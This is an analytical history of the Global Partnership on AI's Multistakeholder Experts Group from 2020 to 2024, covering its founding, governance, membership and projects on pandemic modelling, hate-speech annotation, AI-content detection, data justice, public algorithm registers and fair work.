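# The Multistakeholder Experts Group of the Global Partnership on AI, 2020–2024

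## How the experts group was founded, chosen and governed

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative on the responsible use of AI, which fourteen countries and the European Union launched in June 2020. Its members are governments, but until 2024 most of its substantive work came from volunteers: academics, company staff, campaigners, some officials and a handful of trade unionists. Together they made up the Multistakeholder Experts Group ("multistakeholder" is the diplomats' word for bodies that seat other interests beside governments). The experts split into four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization, and reported every year to a council of ministers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based club of mostly rich countries, hosted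 GPAI's secretariat. In July 2024 the OECD announced that it was merging GPAI with its own AI work, and the experts were to join its existing expert network, as Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) recounts. The merged body kept the name GPAI and had 46 participating countries and regions in April 2026, by the count in NICT's *What is GPAI?*

### The panel that became a partnership

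The experts group began with a proposal from Canada and France. Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced on 7 June 2018 that they wanted an International Panel on AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Canada held the presidency of the G7, the group of large advanced democracies, that year. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) records that Trudeau and ministers from the two countries presented the panel's mandate at a G7 conference in December. The panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that helped establish a consensus on climate change and sets out possible responses. France promoted the idea as "an IPCC of AI", a label that Chivot attacked the same week as the conference in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI” Will Only Set Back Global*. Under the mandate,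 the panel would produce reports and assessments at its members' request, and the analysis was meant "to guide AI policy development".

Six of the G7 governments supported the panel and the United States did not. The commitment that G7 leaders made at Biarritz in 2019, quoted in the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020), was therefore only to keep exploring ways to share AI research, and it did not mention a panel. In WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, from early 2020, Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, said she feared that the group "could be too heavy-handed". She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had an expert network and AI principles that Washington had endorsed. Cédric O, the French digital minister, replied in the same article that western countries needed common rules if they did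 not want a Chinese model of AI surveillance.

Countering China was the argument that persuaded Washington to join the partnership, or at least the reason it gave in public. On 28 May 2020 the science ministers of the G7 (2020) agreed to launch the partnership. The same day Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that shared democratic principles would counter China's record of "twisting technology" against civil liberties, in a story Daily Excelsior ran as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. The day before, the Wall Street Journal op-ed *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) had presented the launch as a choice between rival visions of AI.

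Brookings adds another motive, a wish to shape the new body from inside. It also says the name was changed because of US membership, as the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. That explanation does not quite fit the order of events, since WIRED was already using the new name while the United States was still refusing to join. Perhaps the founders changed the name to persuade the United States to join. Brookings also dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies to 2017 and 2018, a year earlier than the 2018 and 2019 given in the ministers' declaration.

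### Early rules and later ones

The name "Multistakeholder Experts Group" originally referred to a meeting. The French government's draft fact sheet for the panel, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, uses "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary" as the title of an annual conference that was also supposed to implement the panel's work plan. In the launch announcement of June 2020, reproduced in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the name still referred to a yearly event, and Canada was to host the first one that December. By November, GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020) used the name for a standing body on its organisation chart. A year later, GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) used it for the community of all GPAI experts.

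GPAI's council approved revised terms of reference in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. The *Terms of Reference* (2022) differ from the previous year's FAQ in several places, mostly in the governments' favour. The Steering Committee, on which governments and experts sat together, went from five government seats and six non-government seats to six of each. In 2021 the committee's job included establishing working groups and assessing countries that applied to join. From 2022 it could only propose new working groups to the Executive Council, where officials from every member government sat. The Executive Council also assessed the applicants, though the committee could send comments. The national centres that served the experts got a slightly humbler name, changing from "Centres of Expertise" to "Expert Support Centres". The FAQ is a summary for the public and may simplify the rules then in force,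 so some of these differences could be a matter of wording, but the extra government seat is a real change.

### Getting in

Under the 2022 terms, each member government could nominate up to three experts. Anyone else could apply directly by sending the secretariat a CV and a letter that gave their reasons for applying and confirmed their support for the values in the OECD's AI principles. Experts did not need to be nationals of a member country. The Steering Committee recommended names and the Executive Council appointed experts for renewable three-year terms. Both bodies had to work towards a balance between sectors and between government nominees and self-nominees, as well as diversity of nationality and gender.

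The number of experts could not exceed six times the number of members. GPAI had 25 members in 2022, according to its *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* of that year, so the limit was 150. It applied to the whole group rather than to each country. If every government used its three nominations, those 75 people would fill half the places. GPAI took in its first 15 self-nominated experts in 2021, when the community had 100 to 150 people, according to the GPAI FAQ. Governments had therefore picked all the experts at the start.

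GPAI did not pay its experts. They were expected to contribute six to eight hours a month, according to the FAQ, and they paid for their own travel unless a government or employer did. For 150 people, that is roughly the labour of six to nine full-time staff. The group reported delivering 18 projects in 2023. Given the limited hours, it is not surprising that the working groups hired outside help from the start. In 2020 the responsible AI group hired The Future Society through a competitive tender (GPAI, *Responsible AI Working Group Report*, 2020), and the data governance group commissioned a consortium of the University of Edinburgh and the firm Trilateral Research (GPAI, *Data Governance Working Group Report*, 2020).

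The experts elected their chair every year by majority vote, and a chair could win re-election twice. Candidates had to come from science, industry, civil society, trade unions or international organisations, so the officials among the experts could vote but not stand. Joanna Shields chaired the group for its first two years and handed over to Inma Martinez, a technology adviser, at the end of 2022.

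The chair of the experts and the chair of the Council co-chaired the Steering Committee. The other five expert seats went to one person each from science, industry, civil society, labour and international organisations. An expert seat stayed empty if nobody stood for it. The six government seats went to the three countries holding the outgoing, current and incoming chairs of the Council, two more that the Executive Council appointed, and one emerging or developing country. If anyone objected to a decision, it needed a two-thirds majority, which was eight of twelve votes on a full committee. Neither governments nor experts could therefore carry a contested decision without at least two votes from the other side, and any five members could block one.

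### From proposal to ministers

The same terms fix the route that a project had to take, and at each point somebody different could stop it.

1. **Proposal.** A working group put forward its projects once a year, deciding by two-thirds majority, so a little over a third of its experts could kill an idea at birth. Ministers had already approved the year's themes. The experts suggested themes of their own, but the country next in line to chair the Council drafted the list.
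2. **Steering Committee.** The committee assembled the proposals into a work plan. It had to consult the working group about changes, though it did not need the group's consent.
3. **Executive Council.** Officials approved projects by approving the work plan. They voted only if a member objected, and then by two thirds: with 25 members, nine governments could sink the plan. No expert had a vote.
4. **Drafting.** The working group chose three or more project leads, who could work with outsiders if all the leads agreed. Where a partner offered significant money or other support through an Expert Support Centre, the centre had to notify the Executive Council and the Steering Committee beforehand. A single government's objection ended the collaboration.
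5. **Comment and sign-off.** Working drafts or progress reports went to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comments. Neither had a power to refuse the text. Every project lead did, since the output needed the approval of all of them.
6. **Review by the Experts Group.** The full group reviewed outputs before they went to the Council. The terms contain no procedure for a bad review.
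7. **Ministers.** Once a year ministers welcomed and discussed the results. They could issue statements or recommendations of their own "when appropriate". They could not amend a report, and they had no duty to reply to it.

Governments had the most control at the beginning, over subjects, and in the middle, over outside funding. The experts alone controlled the text. The procedure did not require governments to use the reports, and a report could complete the process even if every minister ignored it.

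### Limits, staff and money

The 2022 terms also limited GPAI to work on applying AI and carrying out the OECD principles, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and ruled out work on national defence. The 2018 mandate, by contrast, was for a panel that would guide policy, and some experts had joined expecting to do that, a misunderstanding that later strained relations. The separation from policy was never very sharp, since working groups could still make practical recommendations and one declared purpose of the projects was to help inform members' policy-making.

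The secretariat could give the experts little substantive help because its coordinating role excluded "any technical or substantive aspects" of their work. It served the Council and the Steering Committee, and members funded it in equal shares through voluntary contributions. The Expert Support Centres supported the experts' work. According to GPAI's website, CEIMIA, a new centre in Montreal, covered responsible AI and data governance, while Inria, the national computer science institute, covered the future of work and innovation and commercialization from Paris. Japan's NICT later added a centre in Tokyo. The centres planned meetings, hired contractors, received project funding and ran the elections for the chair and the expert seats on the Steering Committee.

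None of their funding came from the secretariat's budget. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported that Canada had promised up to C$15 million over five years, or about C$3 million a year. The other members had not yet named a figure. Brookings criticises this arrangement, saying that it complicated the funding of the working groups, because governments find it nearly impossible to pay money to another government's centre, and that members came to feel the two founders held control. The revised GPAI terms seem to partly address these problems. They provide for a common fund of seed money under the secretariat, and for national AI institutes in other countries to support particular projects. However, the fund could not open until the Executive Council had written procedures for it.

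### Who the experts were

The four working groups divided the field as follows:

- Responsible AI was to foster the responsible development, use and governance of human-centred AI systems, in line with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A subgroup dealt with AI and the pandemic.
- Data governance was to gather evidence, shape research and run applied projects so that people collect, use, share and delete data for AI in ways consistent with human rights and social benefit.
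- Future of work aimed at an inclusive working life in which AI benefits everyone.
- Innovation and commercialization was to recommend practical ways for companies and research organisations to turn AI research into products and get them adopted.

At the end of 2020, the responsible AI group had 30 members, data governance had 27, and innovation and commercialization had 30 experts from 15 countries, according to GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020). The 2022 ceiling of 150 allowed an average of 37 or 38 experts in each of the four groups, if each expert sat in only one. The Experts Group reached 150 members in 2023. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) gives the breakdown of members in percentages, so the headcounts below are calculated from a total of 150.

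| Sector | Share of experts | People (approx.) | Reserved Steering Committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 56% | 84 | 1 |
| Industry | 21% | 32 | 1 |
| Civil society | 8% | 12 | 1 |
| International organisations | 7% | 10 or 11 | 1 |
| Government institutions | 6% | 9 | none among the experts |
| Trade unions | 2% | 3 | 1 |

The group had only three trade unionists, too few to place one in each working group. Labour still had a reserved seat on the Steering Committee, as did science, which had 84 members. The labour seat would be vacant unless one of the three stood for it. GPAI's introductory slides of 2020 do not list unions among the participating sectors, which suggests that they were something of an afterthought.

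Women made up 33% of the group, about 50 people. Academics were heavily represented from the beginning. In 2020, 63% of the responsible AI group came from universities, and the group said in its report that it hoped for a better balance "in coming months and years". The 2023 annual report contains nearly the same sentence about the shortage of experts from poorer countries.

Governments and GPAI's own publications described the experts as independent, which was much truer of their conclusions than of how they were chosen or what they were allowed to study. Experts served as individuals and did not represent an employer or a country. They had sole responsibility for what their working group published, and every output carried a disclaimer identifying whose views it contained. However, the Executive Council appointed every expert, including those who had nominated themselves, and could exclude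 anyone it judged to have a conflict of interest or to have acted against the shared values. About nine of the 150 experts worked for government institutions, and Martinez, who spoke for the experts on the Steering Committee, was a government nominee. None of this shows that a government ever pressured an author.

An assessment of any GPAI project should therefore establish what governments commissioned, what the experts produced, who used it, and who reported that use. The source matters because the experts themselves wrote many of the accounts of their influence. In her letter at the front of the 2023 annual report, Martinez wrote that some of the group's work had gone into "Executive Orders and AI directives", but she did not name any of them.

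## Projects on pandemics, climate, social media and scaling up AI systems

The responsible AI working group first met on 31 July 2020 and had to present something at GPAI's first summit that December. Its first project was to find out what governments, companies and campaigners were already doing, so that it would not duplicate their work. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, won the tender against eight other bidders and had eight weeks to do the job, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020).

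### The 2020 catalogue and what came of it

*Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI*, which The Future Society delivered in November 2020, listed 214 initiatives from 38 countries and regions. Almost any organised attempt to change how people build or use AI could count, including a law, a code of conduct, a software tool or a regular conference. The report classed 120 initiatives as ethics, 117 as governance and 52 as applied projects for social good, with some in more than one class. Over 58% came from Europe and North America, and three (1.4%) came from Africa. The Future Society warned that the languages its team spoke had probably skewed the list.

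A points system reduced the 214 initiatives to 30. Staff gave each one a mark out of five for its potential to help GPAI and another for diversity and inclusiveness, and dropped those with a total below seven. The remaining 64 got marks on four criteria, including effectiveness and maturity, and 35 scored above 15 out of 20. Staff then removed five that too closely resembled a higher-scoring entry.

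The Future Society found a correlation of 0.36 between the two rounds of marks and took this as grounds for confidence in the first round, which seems generous. The squared correlation is 0.13, so one set of marks accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the other. The true agreement was probably better, since correlations shrink when they cover only entries that have already passed a cut. Still, the first round eliminated 150 initiatives without a full assessment. Most of the indicators also measured inputs and activities, because few of the projects were old enough to have results, so the thirty selected were promising but mostly unproven. They included AI Commons and the AI recommendations of the OECD and UNESCO, and all three organisations had observers in the working group. That need not mean favouritism, as most people would have included the OECD and UNESCO texts.

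The Future Society recommended five committees, on social media, education, drug discovery, climate change and governance, and the working group decided to create them all. The report probably confirmed choices that the members were already making. The co-chairs had raised the idea of committees on 5 October, three days after the kick-off meeting, and GPAI traces the final list to the members' early discussions as well as to the consultants' draft.

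The Future Society had proposed four areas for action. The working group called three of them "especially pertinent" and left out the fourth, which was about designing initiatives for impact. There, The Future Society complained that many AI projects had no clear way of tracking progress, and proposed a common method of assessing their effects, which would have helped with the working group's own projects.

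### From a list of pandemic tools to a forecasting prototype

The working group's pandemic subgroup started in July 2020. Most of its 21 members were technical people who used AI on medical problems, and 13 were academics. They too hired The Future Society, this time choosing it from five bidders, to catalogue AI tools for fighting COVID-19, analyse a selection of them and recommend projects.

The consultants rated 66 of the initiatives by technology readiness level, according to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group* page. These levels usually run from one, for a basic principle, to nine, for a system proven in operation. They do not measure whether anyone wants the product. For example, GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) describes how Mexico's National Institute of Astrophysics, Optics and Electronics developed a tool that diagnosed COVID-19 from medical scans,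 but could not persuade local hospitals that it would reduce doctors' workload. In Canada, the contact-tracing app COVI met public distrust because it collected more sensitive data than most such apps.

The Future Society made four main recommendations and attached 17 smaller ones. The members rated them in a 48-hour online survey, which 12 or 13 of the 21 answered (the subgroup's report gives both figures). Three proposals became priorities: a global framework for governing health data, public education to encourage the use of apps such as contact tracers, and direct support for projects that could bring quick relief. According to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Working Group Report* (2020), every rating these three received was a four or a five out of five. Concrete plans had not yet been made.

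By December 2024 the successor project was building a prototype that makes several epidemic models work together. An epidemic model has settings that nobody can observe directly, such as how easily an infection passes between two people or how far a school closure reduces contact. Modellers calibrate the model by adjusting those settings until its output matches the recorded cases. Two teams can match the records with different values for the same setting, and they will then disagree about the effect of closing schools.

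The prototype calibrates the models for several places at once and keeps the values they share consistent. It searches for those values with a multi-objective genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate sets of values, measures how well each one fits, and mixes and alters the better ones to produce the next generation. Because the algorithm is multi-objective, it scores the different fits separately, so a bad match in one place remains visible even when the match in another is good. The project team then combined the calibrated models into a joint forecast, called an ensemble. GPAI says the ensemble was more accurate than any of the models alone.

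That result is better defined than anything the 2020 subgroup produced, and other modellers can check it. But it measures only accuracy, and it comes from the people who built the prototype. It does not show whether a health ministry would rely on the forecasts in an outbreak, which is a separate matter, as the developers of the Mexican scanning tool discovered.

### Help for developers and companies

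The pandemic catalogue also illustrates the problem behind another project, Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, in which GPAI experts mentored teams that wanted to expand their AI systems. The Future Society found that tools for reading chest scans relied heavily on images from the United States and Europe. If a developer wants to offer such a tool in Mexico, its accuracy in the original hospitals is weak evidence of how well it will work on Mexican patients. The developer therefore needs local scans, which are subject to local privacy law, and doctors to label them while also dealing with the pandemic. Then it has to retrain the model, and developers complained to The Future Society that they had to report to the US Food and Drug Administration each time they wanted to retrain on new data. Making the tool fairer to new patients therefore adds legal work, and a small team may decide to leave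 the model as it is.

The scaling project finished its second year in December 2024. GPAI describes its subject as how to grow responsibly, which is difficult because a larger and more varied user base can amplify bias, each new country has its own culture and rules, and responsible scaling costs money. The project's stated achievement was progress towards an international network for sharing lessons about these problems. Mentoring has an advantage over a report to ministers because the people who receive the advice are the ones who can act on it. The best evidence of success would therefore be changes that the teams made to their systems, rather than the size of the network.

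The working group's climate project also came to address companies. In 2020 the climate committee's task had two sides: using AI against climate change, for instance to make renewable energy as productive as fossil fuels, and reducing the environmental damage that AI itself causes. The working group's guide *AI for net zero*, which GPAI published in December 2024, mostly concerns the first. It offers checklists and a self-assessment for organisations that want to use AI to cut their emissions cheaply, with case studies and lists of AI suppliers for electricity, agriculture, transport and "foundation industries" (the makers of basic materials such as steel and cement). The self-assessment has five themes:

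- finding opportunities to use AI
- staff and skills
- data
- digital infrastructure
- responsible governance of AI

The guide to net zero has no separate theme on AI's energy use, which is an odd gap. Companies can work through a checklist without telling anyone, so it is hard to know who has used the guide.

### Social media: getting inside the platforms

The social media project began in GPAI's first round and was still running at the end of 2024. It started with recommender systems, AI systems that select which posts a user sees. They learn from what people click on and watch, and what they show affects what people click on next. If someone watches a mildly hateful video and the system then recommends more hateful ones, it may be following the user's taste or changing it.

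An outsider who looks at a user's feed cannot easily tell whether the recommender changed what the user seeks out. The company can find out by randomly assigning users to two versions of the recommender, one of which promotes the material in question less, and comparing what the two groups later seek out. If the groups started out alike, the recommender caused any later difference between them. GPAI's *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* explains that the project team reviewed the available methods and concluded that the companies' own were the best. The team therefore proposed a fact-finding exercise in which outside researchers would work inside a social media company and use its internal methods to answer questions of public interest. CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights* page describes the same plan.

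Both accounts describe a proposal, and neither presents results from a platform. The study was hard to arrange because it needed a company's consent, a bad result could embarrass that company, and GPAI had no power to compel anyone. The project's other two strands did not need a platform's permission.

### Asking the Indian public to label hate speech

Platforms also use AI classifiers to find harmful posts and remove them or show them to fewer people. Each company trains its classifiers on its own private set of labelled examples. In *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) argue that companies therefore apply different definitions of harm, that the public cannot examine those definitions, and that pooling the examples would improve every platform's classifiers. They want one shared training set for each region, labelled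 by a representative sample of its residents.

They tested the method on tweets and memes from the periods before national and state elections in India, where political hate speech often leads to violence. *Towards a crowdsourced framework for online hate speech moderation* (Pedreschi, 2024) covers the first stage, which used only tweets. Annotators chose what a platform should do with each post: remove it, downrank it (show it to fewer people), leave it untouched or uprank it. They did not have to decide whether the post met a definition of hate speech. The choice of labels is clever because it makes annotators weigh free speech against harm for every post.

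For posts that should move up or down the feed, the researchers also needed to know how far. In a separate study they showed annotators two tweets at a time and asked which was more hateful. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each tweet a positive score *s*, and the probability that people judge tweet A more hateful than tweet B is

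*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 75% of annotators will pick A. The computer finds the scores that best fit all the answers, so nobody has to compare every possible pair. A collection of 1,000 tweets has 499,500 pairs.

In 2024 the pilot consisted of three annotation studies, two of tweets and one of memes. The researchers also trained three existing language models as classifiers, first on HASOC, an older collection of hate speech examples, and then on the labelled tweets. Chakraborti and colleagues stress that they had few annotators and were developing materials and methods for a much larger exercise. Such a small group cannot represent the Indian electorate, so the pilot could show that the procedure works but not that its labels have democratic authority.

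The design has a problem that a bigger sample would not fix. The classifier is supposed to measure how opinion divides on a post, and the researchers suggest that platforms might be more lenient where people disagree, to keep political debates alive. Suppose a post attacks a minority that makes up 15% of the population, and everyone in the minority votes to remove it while everyone else votes to keep it. The classifier would correctly show a division of opinion, and the platform would become more lenient even though the post's targets all wanted it removed. The researchers accept that laws against hate speech override any vote, but the crowd's judgement matters most for posts that those laws do not cover.

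### No release without a detector

The project's boldest proposal was to make developers show that they could reliably detect a new state-of-the-art foundation model's output before releasing it. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, July 2023) argued that developers should also have to give the public a free tool for checking whether any item came wholly or partly from the model. Half of the paper's 16 authors were invited specialists from outside the working group, including Yoshua Bengio, who had co-chaired it in 2020.

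The paper left the choice of method to the developer. One option is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model puts into its output. Another is to look for statistical differences between human and machine writing. The developer could also keep a log of everything the model produces and search it for matches, as a plagiarism checker does.

Their precedent was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 while it and its partners studied the risks. People were bad at recognising its writing. Classifiers did better, with about 95% accuracy on texts of around 200 words, but this fell to as low as 74% when someone had adapted the full model to a particular subject. OpenAI released the full model anyway and did not repeat the staged process for later models. A revised version of the proposal, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and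 colleagues, 2023), appeared in an academic journal that October.

The European Union's AI Act now contains a related duty in Article 50(2), which differs from the proposal in some important ways. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) quotes Article 50(2) in full.

| | July 2023 proposal | Article 50(2) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers of new state-of-the-art foundation models | Providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text |
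| What they must do | Demonstrate reliable detection before release | Mark output in machine-readable form and make it detectable |
| Public tool | Required, free of charge | Not mentioned |
| If detection works badly | No release | Provider must do what is technically feasible, with regard to cost |
| Exemptions | Left open | Minor editing; some uses in fighting crime |

The law covers more systems than the proposal but requires less of each. The proposal would have barred a company from releasing a model whose output it could not detect, while Article 50(2) allows the company to argue that no better method is known.

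Knott and colleagues write that their proposal "had good traction with policymakers" and influenced the new rules in Europe and the United States. The dates only partly support this claim. The European Parliament had already voted on 14 June 2023 for wording that would require generative models to be transparent about the origin of their content. In their July proposal, the experts cited that vote and recommended a more precise requirement, that developers test a detection mechanism before release and make it available to the public. China had required providers to mark synthetic content in 2022. The experts therefore did not originate the duty, though they may have helped to make it more precise. The final Act requires output to be "detectable", but it does not require the test before release or the public tool.

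A more specific clue is that Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists logging among the possible techniques. The July proposal had favoured logging, which has attracted less attention than watermarks. But the idea came from other researchers, and EU officials could have read their paper directly. In the United States, Bengio and his co-author Stuart Russell discussed identifying AI content at a Senate hearing before President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which asked officials to report on ways to label and detect such content. Their testimony could plausibly have influenced the order, although any influence may owe more to the two witnesses' standing than to GPAI. Knott and colleagues cite no EU or US official who confirms the claim, so for now it rests on the experts' own word.

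Their proposal also assumes that reliable detection is possible, which many people doubt. Changing some of the words in a text can destroy its watermark, and software can paraphrase all of it. If researchers find a statistical difference between human and machine writing, a developer can train the next model to eliminate it. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* adds that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so somebody has to coordinate the developers' detectors. It considers identifying most of the output of popular models a realistic goal, but expects watermarks to be of little use when the stakes are high.

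Knott and colleagues accept much of this and reply that detection is an arms race, like Google's long contest with people who try to manipulate its search results. They say that detectors will sometimes fail, and that the law should make the companies that build the generators responsible for improving the detectors. Logs hold up better against paraphrasing than watermarks do. The companies may also be better at detection than they admit. Knott and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had had an internal detector for two years that was "99.9% effective" on long enough texts. According to the report, OpenAI held it back partly because nearly 30% of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use the service less if it had reliable detection and a rival did not. If that is true, it strongly supports a rule that applies to every company at once.

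Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one human-written text in a thousand would produce a thousand false accusations from a million honest student essays. The paper calls on developers to concentrate on reducing false positives, and suggests that teachers respond to a flag by asking the student further questions. It offers less of a solution for models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no log to search and the user may be able to switch the watermark off.

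## Projects on data, public algorithms, work and small firms

The data governance working group took up data justice in 2021. The project's main product was a set of questions for other people to ask themselves, so its outcome is harder to trace than that of the experts' proposal for AI detectors, which can be compared with a law.

### Data justice

In its 2022 annual report, GPAI defined data justice as fairness in how groups are "made visible, represented, and empowered as beneficiaries" when people collect and use data to develop AI. Privacy law mostly protects individuals. According to *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2025), the project's page on the OECD's AI website, earlier work on data ethics had considered the social effects of data almost entirely in terms of individual privacy.

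Suppose a city complies with privacy law and plans its bus routes from phone location data, with everyone's consent and all names removed. Pensioners without smartphones do not appear in the data, so the planners conclude that nobody uses their bus and cancel it. This harms the pensioners, although nobody has misused their data. A group can also be too visible. A system that predicts people's behaviour from their neighbourhood affects residents who never gave it any data and whose consent it did not need.

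The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, led the project. It built its framework on six pillars:

- power: who controls data and the systems that depend on it
- equity: whether a use of data reduces existing inequalities or makes them worse
- access: who gets the benefits
- identity: how data systems sort people into categories
- participation: whether the people affected have a say
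- knowledge: whose knowledge and experience count

The Alan Turing Institute wrote separate guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. Its guide for policymakers, *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), turns the pillars into questions for each stage of making a policy. GPAI's Montreal centre commissioned the guide, and British research grants paid for part of the work. Extra money from the UK government greatly enlarged the project to include more than 120 interviews and 12 workshops, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice*.

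Twelve partner organisations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania consulted people locally and each wrote a report. They included the Women of Uganda Network, AfroLeadership, the African policy centres CIPESA and CIPIT, Internet Bolivia, ITS Rio, India's Digital Empowerment Foundation and GobLab, a public innovation lab at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. It is unclear what they changed in the framework. The Alan Turing Institute's interim report *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (November 2021) already had six pillars, and the guide of March 2022 still had six. The partners may have changed what the pillars contained or how the guides phrased their questions. However, GPAI's list of the project's achievements includes the partners' reports but mentions no revision that resulted from them, even though participation is one of the framework's pillars.

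Evidence of use is also limited. The institute draws on the project in its own course material, *Widening approaches to data justice research and practice*. At the end of 2022, GPAI was still planning a campaign to discuss with its members how they might implement the recommendations.

The data governance group also worked on data trusts and privacy-enhancing technologies. In a data trust, trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. The group explored how trusts might help cyclists in London, small farmers in India and climate migrants in Peru, and then turned to migration around Lake Chad. GPAI does not report that any of these trusts opened. Privacy-enhancing technologies let people analyse data without seeing all of it. For example, several hospitals can each run a calculation on their own patients' data and share only the results. By late 2022 the group had chosen pandemics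 and urban transport as subjects for demonstrations of these technologies, and had found a partner in Singapore.

### Registers of public algorithms

*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), from a joint project of the responsible AI and data governance groups, divides the tools for disclosing which algorithms governments use into proactive and reactive ones. Governments use proactive tools before anyone asks for the information. The main one is a public register, a website or file that lists the systems in use. Reactive tools include answers to freedom of information requests and disclosures ordered by a judge.

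Requests for source code can produce very different results. A teacher in Catalonia asked for the source code of a program that chose the members of university entrance exam panels. The government's IT centre refused, and in 2017 the regional transparency commission overruled it. In El Salvador, a citizen asked in 2019 for the source code of the health ministry's systems, and the country's information institute responded by making all 49 of them confidential for seven years. People can only ask about an algorithm if they know it exists, which is probably the best argument for registers.

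Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found 83 registers, of which 75 were active. The United States had 37 of the active ones and the Netherlands had 14. The US total is high partly because a presidential order of December 2020 required each federal agency to make its own inventory. The number of registers is also a poor guide to how complete they are. Amsterdam's register contained four systems, while the Dutch national register had 41 entries for Amsterdam but lacked two of those four. A Colombian government dashboard went offline in May 2023 because nobody had renewed the software licence.

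Most registers gave the system's name (69), a description of what it did (68) and the office responsible for it (52). Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found none that gave information on the quality of the data, how often officials overruled the system or whom it had harmed. A citizen could learn, for example, that a welfare office scored claimants for risk, but not whether the scores were any good. They also report finding no register with risk or impact assessments. This seems too harsh, since elsewhere they cite one in San José, California, that publishes the results of an impact questionnaire.

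In the companion report *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) recommend that governments keep registers of systems that continually affect many people, in areas such as health, schools or benefits. They consider requests for information sufficient where an algorithm has a limited effect or only affects isolated cases. A government that wants a register should agree on a minimum set of information, decide who the readers are, write in language they understand and set a timetable for updates. At present, the readers are mainly officials and researchers.

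Arriagada and Garrido also want governments to measure whether registers work, and suggest counting visits, downloads, citations and the number of algorithms listed. Those figures would show whether anyone had looked at a register, but it would be more useful to know how many people had used one to challenge a decision.

Both of them work at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, which runs the Chilean register, one of the project's three case studies alongside the EU's and Britain's. They openly acknowledge that the register lacks money and that successive staff have made inconsistent entries. But they also say it played a part in the debate on Chile's data protection law, and cite a column by Garrido as their source.

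The clearest evidence that a government used the project is from Britain. Since November 2021 the UK has had an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithm. After the GPAI study, the UK's technology ministry asked the Montreal centre to review the template, and the government was considering the centre's recommendations for a future update, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI website. CEIMIA's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* dates the partnership to 2025 and adds that it was also to produce practical guidance for public bodies. These accounts come from the centre and its partners, but they name a ministry and a document, so readers can check whether the next version of the template changes.

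GPAI cannot be credited with the standard or with the decision to make it compulsory, which the UK had announced before the final GPAI reports appeared. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues) dates the requirement for central government to 2024, whereas the OECD post gives 2025. The digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales (2026) cites the study of registers in its transparency tool for public sector AI.

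### Fair work

GPAI paid researchers from Fairwork to write principles for employers that use AI. Fairwork, based partly at the Oxford Internet Institute, had been rating working conditions on gig economy platforms since 2018. By 2022 there were at least 173 sets of AI ethics principles. The researchers' *AI for Fair Work Report* (Cant, Graham and colleagues, 2022) argued that most of these neglected the workplace and that the process of writing them had favoured managers and shareholders over workers.

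They began with a literature review, which grew from 90 items to 311, and revised their first draft with the future of work group. They then interviewed 21 people about the second draft, although the published breakdown adds up to only 20. They deliberately interviewed more people from trade unions and other workers' bodies (eight) than from the private sector (five). The Experts Group itself had few unionists. A focus group of four discussed practical cases, and 117 people answered a survey on the third draft. The survey required them to rank the principles against each other, so they could not give every principle top priority. Fairwork says the bodies consulted included Uber, Microsoft and the International Labour Organization.

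The result was ten principles with benchmarks. For example, if a warehouse used software to set a target for each worker, its owner would have to commit to paying a living wage and respecting the right to organise. The owner would also have to audit labour standards among suppliers, including whoever labelled the software's training data, tell workers what data the software used, and train them to recognise its mistakes. A worker punished for missing a target could demand an explanation and appeal through a system in which workers were well represented. If the appeal succeeded, the owner would have to undo the punishment and correct the process that led to it. Other principles cover discrimination, data protection, safety, job quality, testing before deployment and collective bargaining. An employer that could not meet the principles was not supposed to deploy the system.

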